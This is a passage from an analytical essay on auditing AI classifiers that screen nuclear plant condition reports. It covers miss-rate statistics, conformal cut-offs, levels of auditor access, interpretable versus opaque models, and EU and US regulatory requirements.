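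The sample should include rejected documents because people miss relevant documents too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unread pile can make a review look more complete than it is, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted or rejected. At a plant like Exelon's, this would mean rechecking some of the reports that the system engineer or the committee turned down.

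An elusion rate also means little without the prevalence. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the help page of a widely used review program, recommends a version of the test that samples all documents and also estimates prevalence, partly because prevalence helps users interpret the elusion rate. An elusion rate of 0.2% is excellent when one document in ten is relevant, but when only 0.2% of reports are significant, a plant would get the same rate by dismissing every report unread.

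The legal field has no agreed pass mark that a nuclear regulator could adopt. *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* noted in January 2021 that no recognised body certified review tools or validation protocols. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) offers guidance on testing the steps that exclude documents and on choosing sample sizes. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, criticises practitioners' tendency to use 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2% to 5% regardless of their data. At 95% confidence, a 5% margin requires a sample of about 385 documents.

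### The arithmetic at 40 significant reports a year

A plant with 20,000 reports a year, 0.2% of them significant, has 40 significant reports. Suppose an auditor checks n significant reports and finds that the classifier missed none. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the exact upper confidence limit for an error rate after a perfect record:

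upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted chance of being wrong, 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of no misses in n reports would be (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. With no misses in all 40 significant reports from one year, the limit is 7.2%.

Turning the formula round gives the number of reports needed to show that the miss rate is below a chosen level η:

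n ≥ log α ÷ log(1 − η)

For a level of 2%, n is 149, or nearly four years of significant reports. If the classifier misses one, n rises to 236, or almost six years. For a level of 0.1%, Lonkar's example, the classifier would have to miss none of about 2,995 reports, which would take this plant 75 years to collect.

People also have to find the significant reports without the classifier's help, and they would have to read about 74,500 reports to find 149. A plant could do this by running the classifier alongside its normal screening for four years, but few plants would leave a model unchanged for that long, and each change would restart the count. Old reports help if the plant screened them by hand and kept them out of the training data.

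Checking a random sample of the dismissed reports takes less reading but is less likely to find misses. Suppose 2 of 20,000 dismissed reports are significant. A sample of 1,000 includes any given report with probability 0.05, so the chance of finding at least one of the two is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 15,500 reports. Even a useless classifier that dismissed all 20,000 reports, including the 40 significant ones, would have a fair chance of passing. A sample of 1,000 would contain no significant reports about 13% of the time, and a sample of 385 would contain none 46% of the time.

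These figures assume that the reports are independent, which is optimistic. Lonkar warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent can seriously understate the uncertainty. Similarly, ten reports about one leaking pump are closer to one test of the classifier than to ten.

### Getting more from few significant reports

An auditor can sample most heavily just below the threshold, where misses are most likely if the score ranks reports well. In the example above, reviewers read a quarter of the reports in the 0.10 to 0.50 band and found two misses. But sampling near the threshold cannot rule out that a report describing a subtle failure in bland words scored 0.01. Most of the uncertainty comes from the lowest band, which holds 90% of the reports.

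Engineers can get around the shortage of significant reports by planting test documents. They can write new significant reports, or change the equipment and circumstances in old ones, and feed them through the live system. If the classifier catches all 149 planted reports, this shows a miss rate below 2% without anyone having to read 74,500 real ones. However, the result applies only to reports like the planted ones, and engineers will mostly plant the kinds of failure they already know about. They also have to remove the planted reports before anyone sends a crew to respond to them.

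A second classifier can help estimate how many significant reports the first one missed. Suppose the first finds 36 significant reports and the second finds 30, 27 of which the first also found. If the second classifier's 30 reports are a fair sample of all significant reports, the first has caught 90% of them and missed about 4 out of 40. The estimate fails when both classifiers tend to miss the same reports, as two models trained on the same past decisions easily could. If the first had found all 30 of the second's reports, it would seem to have missed nothing, even if both had missed the same four.

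Four plants of this size would together have 160 significant reports a year, enough to show an average miss rate below 2% if the classifier missed none. Pooling would not strengthen the result for any single plant, because its own 40 reports would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 7.2%. Idaho National Laboratory found that models did worse on another utility's reports, which is a reason to expect real differences between plants. Pooling is most convincing when the plants run the same version of the classifier and describe faults in similar language.

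### When the reviewers disagree

All these calculations treat the reviewers' labels as correct. *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Siow, 2025) reports an aviation trial that shows how unreliable labels can be. At a 2023 workshop, 75 participants, many of them experts in accident investigation, split into nine groups and classified eight real cases as "incident" or "serious incident". International rules require an investigation of a serious incident but not of an ordinary one.

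The groups were divided on two of the eight cases. Investigation agencies had reclassified two others from incident to serious incident, one because of new information and the other to raise awareness of a safety issue, so the second label reflected a decision about publicity as much as a judgement of what had happened. On another case, all the participants agreed on serious incident but gave different reasons. The sample is small, and the agencies that volunteered the cases may have picked difficult ones. Siow proposes a classifier to remedy inconsistent human decisions, but it was trained on the agencies' own labels and reached 77% accuracy against them.

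Small labelling errors can greatly inflate an audit's estimate of missed reports when significant reports are rare. Suppose a sample of 1,000 dismissed reports contains no real misses, but the reviewers wrongly call 1% of ordinary reports significant. They will report 10 misses, and scaling up to 20,000 reports gives 200, five times the number of significant reports the plant has. EPRI's rough figure for human error on important fields was 1 to 2%, so a 1% error rate is realistic. A second reviewer can catch these errors by rechecking only the 10 reports.

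Reports that reviewers wrongly dismiss are harder to catch. A classifier learns from past human decisions, so reviewers may overlook the same subtle failures it does, and the audit will then count those reports as correctly dismissed. Having two people independently read the whole sample would help, but it would double the reading.

Lonkar treats each label as a measurement with its own error and recommends keeping the original labels next to the agreed one. When two reviewers disagree, someone should record whether one of them made a mistake, the document was ambiguous or inconsistent, or the category was badly defined. A plant could then publish its miss rate both with the disputed reports counted as significant and with them excluded. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* uses a less ambitious standard. It compares an assisted review with what a complete manual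 review would have found, so human judgement doesn't have to be perfect. This comparison may be more relevant for a plant that is replacing a screening committee.

### Tested error rates for a closed model

An outsider can correct badly calibrated scores using only the scores and a set of labelled documents. Recalibration replaces each score with the frequency reviewers observed at that score. In the audit example, a report in the top band would show 0.20 instead of a score above 0.80. With enough labels, an auditor can fit a smooth curve through the bands. The vendor does not have to reveal anything about the model, but the labelled documents must resemble the ones the plant will receive later.

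Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, uses the same materials to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. A simple version for a target miss rate of 2% goes as follows:

1. The plant collects 49 significant reports that played no part in training.
2. The current version of the classifier scores all 49.
3. The plant takes the lowest of the 49 scores as its cut-off.
4. From then on, the plant dismisses a report only if it scores below the cut-off, and people read the rest.

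The reasoning does not depend on how the model works. If the next significant report comes from the same mix as the 49, it is equally likely to take any of the 50 places when all are ranked by score. Only the lowest place puts it below the other 49, so the chance that the plant dismisses it is at most 1 in 50. With n labelled reports and a target of α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down.

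This procedure needs only 49 reports, where the earlier calculation required 149, because its 2% is an average over all the sets of 49 that the plant might have collected. An unlucky set puts the cut-off too high, and the chance that the plant's actual miss rate exceeds 2% is 0.98 to the power of 49, or 37%. With 149 reports and the lowest score as the cut-off, the chance falls to 5%, as in the earlier calculation. The procedure also doesn't limit the workload. If one of the 49 reports scored 0.01, people may have to read nearly everything.

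Drift breaks the guarantee when it changes what significant reports look like. For example, a new kind of pump failure may score lower than anything among the 49. A rise in the number of significant reports alone does not break the guarantee, because the cut-off depends only on how significant reports score, but it would make a recalibrated score inaccurate.

A threat also arises when a vendor replaces a hosted model without telling the plant that uses it, because the plant goes on applying its old cut-off to the new model's scores. In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 128 practitioners assessed 43 auditing requirements, and their comments led to one more, on external components and supply-chain dependencies. A plant can partly protect itself by rescoring a fixed set of reports every week. If the scores shift by more than they usually vary between runs, something has changed, but the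 plant needs newly labelled reports to find the new miss rate.

Rare categories are the most awkward case for safety work because the guarantee holds only on average across all significant reports. If one significant report in 50 concerns tampering, the classifier could dismiss every tampering report and still meet the 2% target. A cruder version of the method, which limits the error rate across all reports, would be worthless when only 0.2% of reports are significant, because a program that flagged nothing would meet the target.

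### VERA-8B and the missing certificate

In *VERA-8B*, Liu and Chen (2026) applied a conformal method to financial documents and reported what happened when the statistical guarantee failed. VERA-8B is a small language model that searches companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for nine kinds of audit risk, such as weak internal controls or doubt about whether the company can stay in business. For each risk it flags, it must quote an exact phrase from the filing, and a separate program checks the quotation.

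The conformal step determines which of two answers, "risk" or "no risk", remain plausible for a filing given the labelled examples. If only one remains and the output passes the checks, the system handles the filing automatically. If both or neither remain, or a check fails, a person reviews it. Liu and Chen set the rule using 99 filings, then tested it once on 310 others from companies that appeared nowhere else in the data. The system handled 258 of the 310 automatically (83.2%), finding risk in 76 and no risk in 182, and sent the other 52 to people.

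The error rate among the 258 filings was 1.94%, or five errors. All 182 automatic findings of no risk were correct, so the five errors were presumably false alarms among the 76 flagged filings, nearly 7% of them. For safety screening, false alarms are preferable to missed risks.

Liu and Chen had also decided to issue a certificate for automatic use only if a statistical bound on wrongly accepted outputs met a set target. The bound did not meet the target, so they issued no certificate. They do not report the size of the gap, but the failure is unsurprising given the small samples. Even zero errors in 99 filings shows only that the error rate is below 3.0%, with 95% confidence, and five errors in 258 (1.94%) are consistent with a true rate of about 4%. A vendor could have advertised the 1.94% without the bound, and few customers would have noticed.

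The test was easier than a nuclear plant's would be, because about 30% of the test filings were positive. The labels came from a rulebook that Liu and Chen compiled from auditing standards, filings and past enforcement cases, and they used the same rulebook to train the model. The results therefore show how well VERA-8B learned the rulebook, not how often experienced auditors would agree with the model.

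### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor cannot learn enough from queries alone. It distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds everything inside the model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers material outside the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

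The main objection to black-box testing is that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so an auditor finds only the failures that the chosen inputs trigger. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding rare failures that ordinary test sets miss, including hidden triggers planted in a model. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. And an auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether an error came from the model or from a filter around it.

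Casper and colleagues' table of techniques nevertheless lists test sets as something an auditor can run with black-box access. Measuring the miss rate on a plant's ordinary reports is one such test, and the auditor needn't guess which inputs matter because the plant supplies them. The objection has more force for failures too rare to appear in the sample. Even the basic test requires some outside-the-box information, including at least the version in use and whether the test reports were in the training data.

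Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access. This protects trade secrets, lets auditors apply the same test to different systems, and yields evidence that clearly comes from the system itself. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always enough, because it doesn't show whether the developer followed good practice, but they think auditors often don't need full access to the development process.

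Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and the other side has the burden of proof. A nuclear plant has so few significant reports that the choice of presumption could decide the outcome. If the regulator presumes a miss rate of 2% or more, the plant needs to get through 149 significant reports without a miss to overturn the presumption at the usual 5% level. A good classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would do that only 22% of the time. If the regulator presumes a miss rate of no more than 2%, a critic with one year's 40 significant reports needs at least three misses to overturn the presumption at the same level. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would miss that many in only about one year in three.

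### The veterans' contracts

A June 2025 investigation of an AI tool by the news organisation ProPublica shows what access to code can add to an audit. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote the tool in March 2025 to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day. The tool used older OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable" or not, and it flagged more than 2,000.

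Reporters obtained the code and some of its results from a source, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. Lavingia had also put a version online. In a companion article on the prompts, ProPublica reported that the code sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The prompt exempted "direct patient care" but included little explanation of how a hospital system works. The tool also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. It failed to extract any details of a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, but labelled it munchable anyway.

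A labelled sample would have exposed the wrong values and some of the wrong labels. It would not easily have revealed the 10,000-character limit, because a black-box auditor could discover that only by thinking to move a key passage further down a document. The limit was obvious to anyone who read the code. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument that outside-the-box access is valuable, at least for finding the cause of an error.

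The harm is harder to establish. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before the department cancelled it, and that staff corrected the wrong values. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list, but this does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general counted 435 terminated contract actions, and that the department had given Congress badly inflated values. An official attributed miscalculated values to a dashboard. The senators who requested the review had raised the use of algorithms, but the article reports no finding about the AI tool.

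ProPublica identified serious mistakes, but reading the code did not show what share of the 2,000 flagged contracts the tool had flagged wrongly. To estimate that share, reviewers would have had to agree on what counts as direct patient care and then label a random sample of those contracts.

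## Whether oversight needs reasons or only a proven error rate

An audit can measure how often a classifier is wrong without revealing why it gave a particular score. Some critics think high-stakes decisions need the reasons as well. Others think a well-tested error rate is enough, and that insisting on reasons can do harm. A nuclear plant's operators may have to choose between these views, because the classifier that misses the fewest significant reports could be one that nobody can interpret.

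### What a reviewer can do with a bare number

Suppose a classifier flags a condition report, and the engineer reviewing it receives a score of 0.72 without the reasons or data behind it. The case against such an opaque score is that reviewers improve on the classifier only by catching its mistakes, which requires telling sound flags from spurious ones. Both kinds of flag can score 0.72, so a reviewer who has only the score cannot improve on the classifier.

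Spurious flags do occur. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) cites a medical neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which described the equipment and not the patient. A plant's classifier might learn that one experienced inspector often files significant reports and give that inspector's trivial reports high scores too.

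In document review, however, the reviewer usually has the document too. An engineer who reads about a failed valve can assess the failure without knowing how the classifier arrived at its score. The objection is stronger when the failure is subtle. If the engineer finds nothing alarming in the report, the score may reflect a pattern from earlier failures or just the inspector's name, and the engineer can only guess whether to investigate.

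A score given without reasons is also hard to combine with outside knowledge. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. An engineer who knows that a pump failed last month has the same difficulty with a new report about it. The engineer should treat the report as more worrying than its score suggests if the classifier's only input was the text, but not if the inputs already included the pump's history. With a list of inputs, the engineer could tell which case applies, even without a full explanation of the score.

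### Signing for something one could not examine

Another objection concerns blame. Blaming people for a decision is fair only if they had some control over it and could have known what they were deciding. A reviewer who approves an opaque score cannot examine its basis, so the blame for a mistake falls either unfairly on the reviewer or on nobody, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

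Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reject this conclusion. Physicians operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them, yet they have enough control and knowledge to answer for mistakes. Patients and hospitals also accept explanations doctors give after the fact, so requiring full technical transparency from software may be asking too much.

The comparison with scanners is persuasive only because scanners are tested. Technicians calibrate them and manufacturers state their limits, so a physician can reasonably take responsibility for relying on one. A reviewer at a plant could do the same if they knew the classifier's measured miss rate. Without that measurement, more of the responsibility belongs to the manager who installed the classifier and chose its threshold. It is unclear whether a court would agree. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in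 Cancer*, a medical review, describes the division of legal and professional responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnoses as still unresolved.

The objection also leaves out the reports that matter most for safety, since no reviewer signs for a report that the classifier dismisses.

### Contesting a decision

People harmed by a decision should have a chance to show that it was mistaken. To do so, they need to know what it was based on. An opaque score conceals this, so they cannot properly contest the score, even if it is usually right.

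A low error rate is a poor answer to this objection. Learning that the tool is wrong in only 2% of cases does not help a prisoner wrongly refused parole, whose complaint is that their case is among that 2%.

COMPAS shows how much even partial disclosure could help. It uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that typing errors are common and sometimes determine bail decisions. If 1% of entries were wrong and the errors were independent, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A defendant who could see the entries could correct the errors without understanding the formula.

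Safety screening most affects workers and people who live near the plant, most of whom will never learn that a report existed. The employee who wrote the report is better placed to contest its dismissal. The employee mainly needs to know that the classifier dismissed it and how to get a person to read it. The reasons for the score would help, but they matter less.

### Documents unlike the test sample

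An error rate is an average over the documents that auditors tested. An unusual document may have no counterpart among them, so the measured rate would be the same whether the classifier handled such documents well or badly. The rate therefore gives no reason to trust the score on that document. This is a serious objection for safety, because the plant may have no procedure for an unfamiliar failure.

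In the previous section's tampering example, a classifier could miss every report of one rare kind and still meet its target. Attaching a reason to each score would not solve this problem, because when the classifier dismisses an unusual report, nobody reads the report or the reason.

It would help more if engineers could read the whole model before installing it. Someone reading the list of weighted phrases might notice that no phrase about counterfeit parts had any weight, which a test sample without counterfeit parts could not reveal. This is an argument for models that people can read, but it gives little support to explanations of individual scores.

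### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a table of points, so that people can see how the inputs combine. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret to protect it. An explanation added to a black box is a poor substitute for an interpretable model because it usually comes from a second model that only approximates the first.

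Much of the argument depends on the empirical claim that interpretable models are often just as accurate. Rudin reports that complex and simple methods frequently perform about equally well on data organised into meaningful variables. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had error rates similar to those of a model with three rules. That model predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicted no arrest for everyone else.

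Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms the team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

The grid project is encouraging for nuclear plants because its data included free-text trouble tickets, which resemble condition reports. However, Rudin's general claim is about data that already has meaningful variables, which raw text lacks. A report that a pump "sounds different from yesterday" contains no alarming phrase, so a language model might recognise a problem that a model based on a list of weighted phrases would miss. The accuracy of interpretable models therefore needs to be tested on condition reports themselves.

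Rudin considers two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

The weaker rule would suit nuclear screening, since a vendor could run both models on the same labelled reports, but the result would often be inconclusive. If the black box missed 2% of significant reports and the interpretable model 3%, a plant with 40 such reports a year would miss one more every two and a half years with the interpretable model. To detect a difference that small, the plant would need at least several hundred significant reports, or more than a decade's worth. With fewer, neither the plant nor the vendor could show whether the black box was more accurate. In that case,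 I would expect many engineers to prefer the interpretable model.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The argument that a proven error rate is enough draws on the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked.

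Doctors have harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials refuted that theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped it early because they developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had some theory of why each should work.

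When people only partly understand the causes of something, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. If a hospital rejects a more accurate system because it is opaque, some patients who would otherwise have been treated will go undiagnosed. The hospital may not even gain much transparency, since a doctor's judgement often rests on associations that nobody else can inspect.

Interpretable models can also encourage misplaced confidence. In one well-known project, a neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Their risk was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate but readable model whose weight for asthma they could correct.

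Defenders of opaque systems can fairly reply that the network was suited to predicting who dies under ordinary care, and that it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needs intensive care. They would therefore test a system for the exact decision it will support. But somebody first had to notice what the network had learned about asthma, and a readable model makes that easier. Accuracy also helps patients only if doctors interpret the output well and act on it, so a slightly less accurate system could still produce better results.

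The medical argument is strong, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. Trials justify giving a particular drug for a particular condition, so the equivalent for a classifier would be a test of one version, at one threshold, on one kind of report. A vendor can also change a hosted model overnight, while a drug's composition stays the same after its trial. Finally, researchers follow up the patients in both arms of a trial, but plant staff learn nothing about dismissed reports unless someone reads a sample of them.

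A confidence score that nobody has tested is like a drug compound that has never been through a trial. The high failure rate in drug development is a reason not to prescribe such a compound, and aspirin's success does not justify making an exception.

### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Jongsma develop the same idea into a general account, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Nobody has to understand the process in detail. The account lists four kinds of evidence for reliability, and nuclear plants have published a little of each:

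| Evidence | What it involves | Example from nuclear screening |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with observations | Exelon compared its system's output with earlier human decisions |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether results depend on incidental features of the model | Idaho National Laboratory found that models did worse on another utility's reports |
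| Record of use | Looking at past successes and failures | Utility G used its classifier only for recommendations for almost two years |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists assess the results | Exelon sent its highest-scoring reports to a committee |

Being right most of the time is too weak a standard when the events are rare, because a program that flags nothing would meet it. For safety screening, reliability has to mean a low miss rate, preferably measured separately for the kinds of failure that matter most.

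Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency can do what its supporters want. To make a black box transparent, a developer typically adds a second program that shows which variables produced the result. But the user has no better reason to trust the second program than the first. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, which Rudin also rejects. It does not apply to a model that consists of three rules, because that model needs no second program.

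They reply to Rudin that insisting on interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of using AI at all. That would be true only if interpretable models were clearly worse at the task, so tests could settle much of the disagreement. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent. It says that reliabilism does not require transparency, but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

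Even a reliable result does not determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe. A plant makes a similar choice when it decides how much staff time to spend on avoiding one more miss, and it cannot make that choice from an error rate alone.

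In their published reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. One was that being justified in believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledged that several commentators had questioned the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

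None of this supports relying on an untested score, because the theory gives no reason to believe an output without evidence of reliability. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that a panel of experts reached a similar view, agreeing that people should promote only warranted trust in medical AI, meaning trust that is justified, plausible and well grounded.

The question is harder when a score has been tested on too few significant reports, and a plant may need years to collect enough. Until then, a readable model has an advantage, because engineers can compare its weights with what they know about the equipment. Reasons that look sound can still be wrong, though, as the surgeons' reasons for radical mastectomy were.

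### Policies that assume capable reviewers

Both sides tend to assume that a competent person will use the reasons or the error rate well. Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. In Yorke's summary, the policies often rely on assumptions about reviewers' abilities that need empirical support. Green also worries that a nominal human check can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and would have agencies show that the proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm.

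More recent work is mostly about how to get that evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, with experiments, which are more informative but take more resources. A checklist can confirm that a plant has appointed and trained a reviewer. To find out whether the reviewer catches errors, the plant would have to put some known errors in the documents the reviewer checks.

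Yorke (2026) adds that even capable reviewers can catch only the errors that reach them. In the experiment described earlier, the share of outputs that one review rule sent to a person depended heavily on the configuration. A policy of testing only the reviewer would not reveal this difference.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires a provider, usually the developer, to make such a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. They must also describe the system's ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". An opaque classifier with a declared accuracy could well comply, therefore.

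According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible for human oversight of a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. The article does not set a share of errors they should catch, and a reviewer who is aware of automation bias may still show it.

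Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

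It is unclear whether the Act would cover screening at a European nuclear plant. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The 2026 regulation excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or automation, and a vendor might argue that its classifier only saves time. But under the same regulation, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A classifier could meet that test if it dismissed a report about a failing cooling pump.

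Article 86, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most Annex III systems if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right does not extend to safety components in critical infrastructure, which, as the law firm Steptoe notes, include those in electricity supply. If a screening classifier did count as a safety component, its reviewers would gain protections under Articles 13 and 14, but people living near the plant would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

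The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, the starting date given by Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025). The later postponement covers parts of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX. But the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so until December 2027 a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

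For many people, older data-protection law matters more than Article 86. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation provides one for certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what that right involves in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

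The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

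A low error rate would not satisfy this right, because it is a right to reasons. Rudin doubts that the kind of explanation the court suggested is adequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. The ruling concerns decisions about people based on their personal data, so it would rarely apply to a report about a pump.

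Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the US federal quality-assurance rule for nuclear plants, requires measures to ensure that conditions adverse to quality are "promptly identified and corrected". For significant conditions, the plant must also determine the cause, prevent a repetition, and document what it found and did. The criterion doesn't mention algorithms or acceptable error rates, so it neither bans an opaque classifier nor approves one with a 2% miss rate. The plant has to satisfy the regulator that its measures work. Criterion I lets the plant delegate the work to a contractor, but the plant remains responsible for any reports a vendor's software misses.

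The documentation requirement covers significant conditions that the plant has identified, not ones that screening software misses. It therefore does not itself require a record of why a classifier dismissed a report. This is a weakness because investigators would later want to see that record.

### How much the rules leave to organisations

Yorke looked for more specific requirements in 37 official documents (19 from the UK and 18 from the EU) that were current in October 2026 and covered AI in public services. Under both sets, organisations should test AI outputs before use, monitor them, test again after changes, and have people review them where the stakes are high. But organisations still have to make most of the important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough.

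The AI Act requires providers to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance but lets them choose what those are. For many Annex III systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance. A UK government testing framework suggests, as an illustration, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That threshold might be sensible for a tool that summarises letters, but in nuclear screening a program that dismissed every report would easily meet it, because far more than 80% of reports should be dismissed.

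This freedom also lets an organisation report a flattering number. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the baseline's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. The passages Yorke compared with this result do not specifically address the effect of dropping disputed cases. The UK's template for public transparency records allows a body to leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, so an outsider could not tell which version a published accuracy figure described.

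There are good reasons to give organisations some freedom. They know their own tasks, and one pass mark is unlikely to suit both a benefits office and a reactor. Yorke accepts this but wants organisations to justify their choices. The analysis has limits. Yorke coded the documents with AI assistance, reports no agreement rate with a second coder, and left out national guidance from EU member states. The analysis also covers only what the documents say, which may differ from what public bodies do.

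Yorke proposes a short record for each system. It would state the intended use, the version tested, any cases left out of the test, the rule for sending outputs to reviewers, and what would trigger further action. It would also name the person responsible for the assessment and list any untested properties. A plant could complete the record without examining how the system works internally, and an auditor could quickly see whether anyone had measured the miss rate. Yorke has not tested whether these records would improve decisions.

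## Sending uncertain documents to human reviewers

Organisations that screen documents with a classifier usually choose a range of scores, called the review band, and send the documents in that range to human reviewers. Yorke's proposed record would show an auditor where an organisation had set the edges of the band, but not whether they were in the right place. The right place depends on how much a review costs and how much harm a missed document would do.

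### When a plant may dismiss a report

Suppose a review costs c, a miss costs L, and reviewers recognise every significant report they read. If a report has probability p of being significant, dismissing it costs p × L on average, while reviewing it costs c. Dismissal is therefore cheaper only if

p < c ÷ L

C. K. Chow worked out the general rule for programs that may reject a case, meaning decline to decide it, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two categories, in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. If p is the estimated probability that the answer is "yes", the program answers "no" when p is below c, answers "yes" when p is above 1 − c, and otherwise passes the case to a person. With c = 0.2, a person reviews the cases where p is between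 0.2 and 0.8.

Exelon's system dismisses reports scored below 50% and sends those above it to people. Alvey and colleagues published this cut-off without any costs, so the costs it implies are inferred here. If the score is a calibrated probability, dismissing a report at 49% makes sense only if a miss costs no more than about two reviews. EPRI found that review cost $112 per report at one utility, which would put that limit at about $224. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews, or $112,000, the cut-off should be 0.1%.

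So either the 50% is not a probability, or the relative harms of misses and false alarms do not justify using it as the cut-off. The first is more likely, since the designers deliberately favoured false alarms over misses. They may have chosen the cut-off because the test results looked acceptable there, which is reasonable. But then the case for the system's safety depends on the measured miss rate, which was 2% on the test reports, and not at all on the 50% figure.

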